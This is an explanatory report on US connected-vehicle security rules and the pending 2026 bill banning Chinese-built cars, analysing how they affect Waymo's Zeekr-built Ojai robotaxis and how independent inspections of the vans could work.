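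These figures are a forecast, and the number of people who now do this work is not public. While BIS was drafting the rule, one company or trade group warned that two staff members could not process all the filings. In response, BIS raised its estimate of legal staff from one to two but kept its estimate of 20 hours per filing.

The best-known action under the rule so far is the refusal of Polestar's application, which was not a penalty. Reports about Polestar, Volvo and Waymo mention no fine or finding of violation. There has been little time for either, since the main bans begin with model year 2027, and the rule does not require BIS to announce any violations it finds.

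### Whether Waymo has to file anything

Waymo may not have to submit a software declaration to BIS, because the rule excludes software with no foreign interest. BIS set this limit because it issued the rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives the president powers over property in which foreigners have an interest. That law does not let BIS regulate a purely domestic sale of purely American software.

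In one BIS example that resembles Waymo's position, an American manufacturer buys self-driving software from an American company that develops it entirely in the United States. A foreign investor owns 15% of the software company but has no board seat and no control over it. The manufacturer does not have to file.

Waymo's software could contain some foreign code and still qualify. BIS does not require a declaration if the only foreign interest is in open-source code or in older code that the rule exempts. A licence from a foreign software company would create a foreign interest, as would a contract for that company to maintain the code or share in the profits, but employing foreign engineers would not. Such an interest seems more likely in Waymo's connectivity software than in the driving system it developed itself, but Waymo has not published a list of components.

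Waymo has made a similar argument before. WIRED's *Waymo Finds Way Around US Restrictions* (2025) reported that, in comments to the Commerce Department in 2024, Waymo argued that the rule should not cover its vehicles because Americans own and install all the connected technology. This suggests Waymo might see no need to file, though it could have filed anyway as a precaution.

The connected vehicles rule leaves out software with no foreign interest, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Connected Vehicles Final Rule* (2025) tells all manufacturers to file every year, "with limited exemptions", and refers readers to the rule for details. The guide also counts as a manufacturer any American company that adds self-driving software to a connected vehicle "for sale or operation" in the country. The words "or operation" are not in the regulation, but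 they suggest that the bureau considers robotaxi fleets part of its job.

This arrangement is weak because each company decides for itself whether a foreign interest exists. If Waymo decides that its software has none, it files nothing with BIS. The ten-year record-keeping duty might not apply either, because it covers only transactions that need a declaration or an authorization. BIS could still open an investigation and issue subpoenas, but without a filing it would have less reason to do so.

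No declaration or advisory opinion about the Ojai is public, but either could exist unpublished. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* points out that companies can also get informal guidance by email. Waymo may have done so. Vans from before model year 2027 need no software declaration. Waymo could clear up much of this without revealing any trade secrets by saying whether it has filed and, if not, why.

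Much of the gap should close when the hardware ban begins. BIS assumes that any import involves a foreign interest, so an importer cannot avoid a hardware declaration by calling its technology American. Once the ban begins, Waymo will have to declare its modems or their main chips if it imports them.

### Road safety, California and customs

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal road-safety regulator does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it tests some of them afterwards and investigates defects. Its guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. It can act when a security flaw makes a car unsafe, as it did after independent researchers found the flaw behind the Jeep hack.

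NHTSA also requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Those reports could reveal a pattern, such as several Ojais braking without cause, but they would not expose a part that was copying data or was set to fail on a future date.

Some companies wanted BIS to adopt the same self-certification approach. BIS declined because the road-safety standards were not written to deal with hostile governments and because it wanted to know about problems before the cars were on the road. Yet the declaration is also a form of self-certification. The main difference is that a company must sign it and send it to BIS in advance, which at least gives a named person a reason to ask questions.

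On paper, California goes further than the federal road-safety regulator. Since 2018, it has required companies that want to offer driverless service to certify to the Department of Motor Vehicles that their cars meet current industry standards for preventing, detecting and responding to cyberattacks. The requirement covers false commands to the vehicle's controls, so it could in principle apply to a Zeekr part that imitated the Waymo Driver. But companies certify their own cars, and the industry standards mainly address attacks by outsiders.

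The state can suspend a company's driverless permits. It did this in 2023 to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Waymo would therefore risk its largest market by making a false statement about security. But the threat of suspension deters only statements that a company knows are false, and Waymo might not know what is inside a Zeekr controller.

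Customs officers could inspect the vans before Waymo does any work on them. They might notice an ordinary modem but would be unlikely to find a hidden radio. Customs paperwork focuses on the country of origin, which BIS complains can hide a Chinese-controlled supplier based in another country. The Ojai's own origin is not in dispute, since Waymo pays a very large duty because of it.

### How Europe does it

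The European Union requires vehicles to be approved before sale under UN Regulation 155, an international agreement on vehicle cybersecurity. The requirement has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not take part in the agreement.

A manufacturer must first show a national authority that it has a sound system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from its suppliers. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each type of vehicle. The authority, or a laboratory working for it, reviews the manufacturer's risk assessment and tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protections described in the paperwork. After that, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

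This is much closer to what Fix asks for, because someone other than the manufacturer sees the evidence before the public rides in the car and can refuse approval.

However, it would not settle the argument about China. The regulation does not forbid manufacturers from keeping remote access to their vehicles, as Yutong did with its buses in Norway. Chinese carmakers, including Zeekr, sell cars in Europe under the same system. The manufacturer also writes the risk assessment that the authority reviews, and a manufacturer acting for a government would be unlikely to list itself as a threat.

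BIS considered the regulation and several industry standards, and rightly decided that none was enough to deal with suppliers controlled by a hostile country. But it chose to check where technology comes from instead of how well it is protected, when it could have argued for both. An Ojai could pass the American check with poor security, or pass the European one with a Chinese company still connected to it.

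### What an independent inspection would involve

Missy Cummings is right that someone would have to examine the vans to settle whether they contain hidden sensors. To be useful, inspectors should examine some vans as they arrive from China and others after Waymo has finished with them. They should choose the vans themselves, at random, so that neither company could prepare a clean one, and they should be free to publish their main findings. BIS's conditions for outside assessors, which exclude Chinese-controlled firms and take financial ties into account, would be a sensible starting point for choosing the inspectors.

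The cheapest step is to check newly arrived vans for radio transmissions in a shielded room. Inspectors would imitate the mobile network and satellite positioning signals that a van would receive while driving around San Francisco. This would directly test Waymo's claim that the vans arrive disconnected, at least with respect to working transmitters. It could not rule out a device that activates only when it receives a signal the inspectors did not send.

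That is why they would also need to take some vans apart. They would list every circuit board, chip and antenna, and compare them with the design documents and with the same parts from other vans. An unexplained radio chip would stand out. A teardown is much less likely to reveal an extra function built into a chip that belongs in the van, because the chip would look the same as an unaltered one.

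Firmware takes longer to inspect. Inspectors would copy the programs out of the brake, steering and battery controllers and look for undocumented commands or ways to install new software. They could set a controller's clock forward to see whether the controller failed on a future date. If the suppliers provided their source code, inspectors could compile it themselves and check that the result matched the program in the van. These checks can't prove that a large program is harmless, because harmful code might run only after an unlikely combination of events.

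Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, shows how difficult it is to check that equipment is secure. Starting in 2010, a special centre examined Huawei's equipment for British networks, and a board led by government officials later oversaw its work. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had reviewed was the code running in the equipment. But the centre did find serious faults in Huawei's engineering that the company's own assurances would not have revealed.

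Once inspectors have studied a version of the firmware, they can calculate its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Waymo could then compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the firmware in every van at Mesa. A malicious controller might output a false copy of its firmware, so inspectors would still need to read some memory chips directly.

The inspectors would also test the separation between Zeekr's parts and Waymo's. An inspector could connect a laptop in place of a brake controller and try to reach the modem, then start from the modem and try to reach the brakes. If either attempt succeeded, Waymo would have a fault to fix. Two failed attempts would show only that the barrier withstood those attacks on that version of the software, so the inspectors should repeat the test after major updates.

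How many vans inspectors need to examine depends on how many a saboteur has altered. If one van in ten is altered, each van chosen at random has a 90% chance of being clean. The chance that 29 in a row are clean is 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%. The table applies the same reasoning to a fleet of 5,000 vans, close to the import forecasts for the end of 2026. It assumes that inspectors recognise every altered van they examine.

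| Altered vans, out of 5,000 | Vans to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 29 |
| 250 | 59 |
| 50 | About 290 |
| 5 | About 2,250 |

Sampling therefore works best against the most dangerous kind of sabotage. A saboteur who wants to block roads in several cities has to alter hundreds of vans, and inspectors could probably catch that by examining a few dozen. Even if the inspectors destroyed all 29 vans in the first row, the vehicles would cost about $2.5 million at the current rate of duty, plus the laboratory work. Sampling is much less useful against someone who has put a listening device in five vans.

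The inspectors would have to take new samples when Zeekr changed its parts or suppliers, because finding no problems in a van from 2025 is little evidence that one built in 2027 is secure.

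## Bills that would ban vehicles by where they are built

The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026, now before Congress, would ban cars built in China even if an American company supplied all their software and radios. It would stop Waymo from importing Zeekr's vans, regardless of how secure they are. The House may vote on the bill in the week of 7 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

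Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin introduced the bill on 29 April. Two Michigan representatives, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Debbie Dingell, introduced an identical bill in the House on 11 May, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026). On 2 December the four announced that they had agreed on a revised version for both chambers. The original text shows in detail how the sponsors wanted the ban to work, but some of the wording has changed in the revised version, which the House is due to consider.

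### What the original bill would ban

The main ban in the original text, the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), would start on 1 January 2027. It would prohibit importing, manufacturing, selling or reselling a connected vehicle in the United States, or introducing one into interstate commerce, if its country of origin was China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The country of origin can be where the vehicle was made, or the country whose government controls, or has jurisdiction over, the company that made or supplied it. The ban would also cover any vehicle designed in one of the four countries. The Ojai's Swedish design would not help Waymo, because designing a vehicle elsewhere does not exempt it.

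The bill would also ban a connected vehicle if Chinese companies held more than 15% of its manufacturer's shares, votes, board seats or other means of control. For companies that make software or connectivity hardware, the limit is 25%. The present rule has no fixed percentage, so BIS has to judge whether a Chinese owner is dominant.

The software ban would also start on 1 January 2027 and the hardware ban on 1 January 2030. The bill lists more connectivity hardware than the current rule does. It includes the electronics that monitor and manage a battery, which BIS had declined to cover, as well as airbags and seatbelts. The Commerce Department would apply the ban to newly covered items between 2030 and 2032.

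Brake and steering controllers are not on the list, and the bill keeps the present rule's exemptions, including the one for firmware, at least until the department reviews them, starting in 2030. The bill would therefore block Zeekr's brake firmware only because it would block the whole van. A car built in Korea or Georgia could still contain a Chinese brake controller.

| | Connected Vehicle Rule | Original bill |
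|---|---|---|
| Van built in China without a radio | Outside the vehicle bans | Banned, even if an American company connects it later |
| Chinese ownership of a carmaker | No fixed limit | More than 15% triggers the ban |
| Start of the vehicle ban | Model year 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Battery electronics | Not covered | Covered, starting between 2030 and 2032 |
| Civil penalty | At most $368,136 per violation when BIS issued the rule | At least $1.5 million per violation |
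| Permission to make an exception | BIS decides and does not publish it | The department publishes a list, and Congress can object |

The penalty would be the greater of $1.5 million and five times the value of the transaction, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Suppose Waymo illegally imported 100 vans at their declared value of $38,000 each. If each van were a transaction, the minimum penalty would be $150 million. If the shipment were one transaction, the minimum would be $19 million, five times the vans' total declared value.

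The bill would also require every company that imports, makes or sells a connected vehicle to certify beforehand that the ban does not apply. Under the present rule, Waymo can file nothing if it decides that its software has no foreign interest. It would lose that option unless the department treated this limit on filing as one of the exemptions the bill preserves.

### Whether it would catch a van finished in Arizona

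Waymo's argument under the present rule depends on the van having no connection when it crosses the border. The original bill would remove that argument. First, it counts a vehicle as connected if its maker designed or originally equipped it to communicate wirelessly, "regardless of whether such capability is enabled, disabled, or removed" when it enters the country. Second, its ban on Chinese-built vehicles applies whether or not the connectivity and driving technology is on board, and even if a company "will" install it after importation.

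A court would very probably find that the bill covers the Ojai. Waymo could argue that the base vehicle was not "designed" to communicate if Zeekr designed it without a modem and never fitted one. But Zeekr designed the van to become a robotaxi, which has to communicate. The clause about later installation would also have little purpose if a van without a radio could never count as a connected vehicle.

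The revised House text would bar companies from importing, manufacturing or selling "motor vehicles" primarily designed or manufactured in one of the four countries, or by a "foreign entity of concern", according to EconoTimes. If that description closely follows the bill's wording, it would no longer matter whether the van is connected.

Waymo's work in Mesa would not change where the imported van was made. Waymo might argue that it does much of the finished robotaxi's manufacturing there, but that argument would be weak because Zeekr's van accounts for at least 60% of the estimated combined cost of the van and Waymo's equipment before duty.

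Older vans may be exempt from the vehicle ban for a time. The original bill preserves any "exclusion or exception" in the present rule, which exempts vehicles from before model year 2027. Waymo could argue that this lets it keep importing vans labelled model year 2026 after the ban begins. But the sponsors gave the vehicle ban a calendar date, which weakens that argument. The revised text, as EconoTimes describes it, keeps a calendar date for vehicles while applying the software ban by model year, which suggests that the drafters intended the difference.

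Waymo could also apply for an authorization. To grant one under the original bill, the Commerce Department would need "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding legal standard, that the vehicle posed no undue risk of data theft or remote control and no risk to critical infrastructure or the American industrial base. The department would have to send Congress its reasoning 60 days before granting the authorization, and Congress could block it by passing a resolution.

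This procedure would address some of the complaints about the Polestar and Volvo decisions, since the department would have to publish a list of its approvals and, where possible, its reasons for them. It would not have to explain its refusals. The reference to the industrial base would also let officials openly weigh jobs and factories, which the present rule does not mention. Authorizations that BIS has already granted, such as Volvo's, would normally last until 2032.

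One further exception covers vehicles that an American company without large Chinese owners imports solely for testing and evaluation. Waymo could use it to study a Zeekr van but not to carry paying passengers in one.

### What would happen to the Ojais already in the country

Ojais already carrying passengers could probably stay in service. The original bill bans importing, making, selling and introducing vehicles, and continuing to run a taxi that entered service last year doesn't naturally fit any of those terms. The bill's definition of resale also excludes vehicles that a company bought for its own use, so Waymo could probably sell its used Ojais. EconoTimes's report on the revised text mentions nothing that would take existing vehicles off the road.

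That is an inference from what the original bill prohibits, because the bill has no clause that expressly protects vehicles already in service. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to write regulations banning any specific transaction that it found to be an unacceptable threat to economic or national security, and "transaction" includes the use of a vehicle, its repairs and its software updates. Officials could use this power to ground the fleet if they found something alarming in a Zeekr controller, but they seem unlikely to do so otherwise.

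The legal position of the vans waiting in Mesa on 1 January, perhaps several hundred of them, is less clear. Waymo would have imported them legally, but would still have to finish them and put them on the road. The present rule counts adding a self-driving system as manufacturing, which helps Waymo. Under the bill, the same reasoning could ban the work in Mesa, because Waymo would be manufacturing a connected vehicle from a base that a Chinese company supplied. Waymo could argue that "manufacture" should have its ordinary meaning and that Zeekr had already built the vans. The original bill does not define "manufacture" or "introduction into interstate commerce", so Waymo would need a ruling from the department, which would have 45 days to give one.

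A ban would therefore stop the number of Ojais from growing, but vans imported before the deadline could run for years with the same Zeekr parts. People who think those parts are dangerous would still have reason to want an independent inspection after the bill passes.

### What lawmakers and Waymo have said to each other

Moreno challenged Waymo over its Chinese vehicle at the Senate hearing in February. Twelve weeks later, he introduced a bill that covers cars whose technology is installed after they are imported, as it is in Waymo's Ojai. The bill does not name Waymo, and its drafters may also have had other companies in mind, because the same clause would stop a Chinese carmaker from shipping ordinary cars without modems and having dealers install the modems.

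Waymo has not publicly fought the bill. In September a spokesperson told Axios that the company supports "the broader aims of the industry and the bill's authors" and pointed out that its driving system is American. The spokesperson added that the House and Senate bills contain "strict protections with which we intend to comply".

This answer is more guarded than Waymo's answer about the Connected Vehicle Rule, which it expected to have no effect on the Zeekr vans. Complying with the bill would probably mean that Waymo stopped importing its main vehicle, and Waymo did not say whether it expects an exemption, plans to switch to another car or hopes that Congress will soften the text. Companies also tend to say they support the "broader aims" of a bill when they would like to change the details.

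### The case for a ban by origin

The best security argument for the bill is that it covers parts the present rule does not, such as Zeekr's brake and steering controllers. Banning the van would keep the firmware in those controllers out of the US. Scott Paul, president of the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an industry and union group, makes a broader argument in a statement published by Senator Bernie Moreno's office. He calls modern vehicles "rolling computers" and says they pose unacceptable risks when Beijing can influence their software or hardware.

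A ban by origin is also easier to enforce. An official applying the present rule to an Ojai has to know who wrote which program, what processor it runs on and whether the van has a radio. Under the bill, a customs officer mostly needs the shipping documents, which already show that the van comes from China. The ownership test is harder to apply because someone has to trace shareholders through holding companies and funds, but the government is familiar with that work, and it does not require examining firmware.

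The sponsors talk about jobs at least as much as about spying. A summary from Senator Bernie Moreno's office, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), argues that cheap, subsidised Chinese cars are "crushing local industries" abroad and that Congress must protect the millions of Americans who work in the car industry. According to the bill's findings, China exports nearly eight million vehicles a year, about twice as many as any other country. Dingell also cites forced labour and government subsidies in the December announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026).

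These economic arguments apply only loosely to the Ojai. Zeekr makes the van for a single American customer, Waymo, which pays a duty larger than the van's price, so it hardly undercuts cars sold to the public. Still, Waymo might otherwise buy its vans from a factory in Georgia or Michigan, and its planned fleet of 20,000 would be a modest but meaningful order for a carmaker.

### The case against it

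A ban by origin is a blunt way to deal with a security risk because it doesn't account for what a company has done to reduce that risk. Waymo could replace every control unit in the van and publish the results of an outside inspection, and still be unable to import another van without an authorization. If the danger is in the firmware, the bill covers it unevenly, because a car assembled in an allied country could carry Chinese brake controllers that nobody had checked.

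The original bill would also ban some cars from American brands. A joint venture builds Ford's Lincoln Nautilus at a factory in Hangzhou, so the car would be banned even if Ford replaced all of its connected technology. Supporters would presumably welcome this, since they want Ford to build its cars in the United States, but that goal has little to do with whether the cars spy on their drivers.

Lawmakers argued most about European carmakers and the price of electric cars. Chinese entities own 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which puts the company over the 15% limit. It lobbied to raise the limit to 25% but failed to win enough support on the Senate committee, according to CarDealershipGuy News' *Senate panel advances bill that could force Mercedes-Benz to reduce Chinese ownership*. Moreno answered that Mercedes would have until 2030 to comply and could get a waiver if necessary.

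Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, warned in July that the bill would need substantial changes to become law, as Li (2026) reported in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*. Li writes that senators also disagreed about costs for American makers of electric vehicles. The battery clause probably explains some of that disagreement, because a carmaker in Tennessee or Texas may buy batteries with electronics from China. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, said it could not determine the cost to companies.

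The car dealers' trade group, NADA (2026), backs the bill's goals but says it will look out for "unintended consequences for dealers and American jobs". Some dealers worry about Volvo, whose Chinese ownership is far above the 15% limit. Moreno told them in an interview, "Volvo will figure it out. Mercedes will figure it out" (CBT News, *Sen. Bernie Moreno says bill protects dealers*). Volvo's existing authorization gives it some years to comply, but Geely Holding would have to sell most of its stake to get below the limit.

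A ban would mainly delay Waymo, which wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Suppose it has imported 5,000 Zeekr vans when the ban starts. Even if it still has all 4,488 vehicles it had in November, and none of those were already Ojais, it would have fewer than 9,500. Waymo would have to find more than 10,500 other vehicles in a year, and the obvious replacement was still in testing in September.

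If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, as Waymo maintains, a delay that leaves fewer of them on the road would mean more people get hurt. Supporters of the ban could reply that keeping a possible weapon out of American cities is worth a delay of a few months. Both arguments rest on guesses about large, uncertain effects. A ban that starts in January would almost certainly cause the delay, but nobody has shown that a Zeekr van contains anything harmful.

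### What Waymo could use instead

Hyundai's Ioniq 5 is the most likely substitute. The South Korean company builds the electric car in Georgia, so the car should pass both the origin and ownership tests. Axios reported in September that the Ioniq 5 robotaxis were still being tested but could soon replace the Ojai in the United States.

Waymo's driving system is modular, but Waymo has to adjust the software and test the combination when it moves the system to another car. The cameras and lidars sit at different heights and have different blind spots, and the car brakes and turns differently. In California, Waymo would also need the state's approval. The Ojai opened to all riders about nine months after getting its driverless permit.

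The Ioniq 5 would save Waymo the import duty, but Hyundai's price for one with backup brakes and steering is not public. The Ioniq 5 is an ordinary five-seat car, so passengers would lose the van's sliding doors and some of its space.

The ownership test applies wherever the manufacturer builds its vehicles, so Geely could not satisfy it by moving production of the van from Ningbo to a Zeekr factory in Europe or Mexico. Waymo would need an unrelated company to make the van, and probably to take over much of its design and supply chain.

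Axios suggests that Waymo could still send future Zeekr vans to robotaxi markets overseas, where they would not face the American duty either. This would protect some of what Waymo has spent on developing the vehicle but would not help its American fleet.

Waymo can also import as many vans as possible before the deadline. The forecasts for 2026 imply about 450 arrivals a month from September to December, up from roughly 325 a month earlier in the year. The increase could be stockpiling, but Waymo is trying to quintuple its fleet and would import more vans anyway.

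### Where the bill stood in early December

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 22 July, as Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) reported. The committee adopted technical changes and an amendment from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, on telling used-car buyers about replaced airbags, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026). Cruz's warning then left the bill's future in doubt for more than four months.

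Mercedes-Benz lobbied against the ownership limit in the summer, but the December agreement changed its position. On 3 December, it and the United Auto Workers came out in favour of the bill, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US* (2026). The company's support suggests that the negotiators found a way for it to stay in the American market. The Teamsters, the machinists' and steelworkers' unions and the main association of parts suppliers also back the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026).

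The revised text would end the restrictions after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them. Each extension could last up to five years. The reported penalties are the same as in the original text.

House leaders scheduled the measure as a standalone bill, H.R. 8730, instead of attaching it to the annual defence bill or a transport bill. They may bring it up under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Stumpf writes in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that many people expect it to reach that majority. If it fails, lawmakers could put restrictions in a House bill on self-driving cars, whose contents list already includes a section called "Protecting the security of connected vehicles" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*,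 2026).

President Trump's position is harder to predict. Stumpf notes that he has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States, which the bill would forbid. A two-thirds vote in the House would match the majority needed there to override a veto, but the Senate would also need two-thirds.

IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) reports that neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December. If it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. A new bill could still pass, since two of the four sponsors are Democrats and the unions support them. But it could hardly take effect on 1 January 2027, and each month of delay would let Waymo import several hundred more vans.
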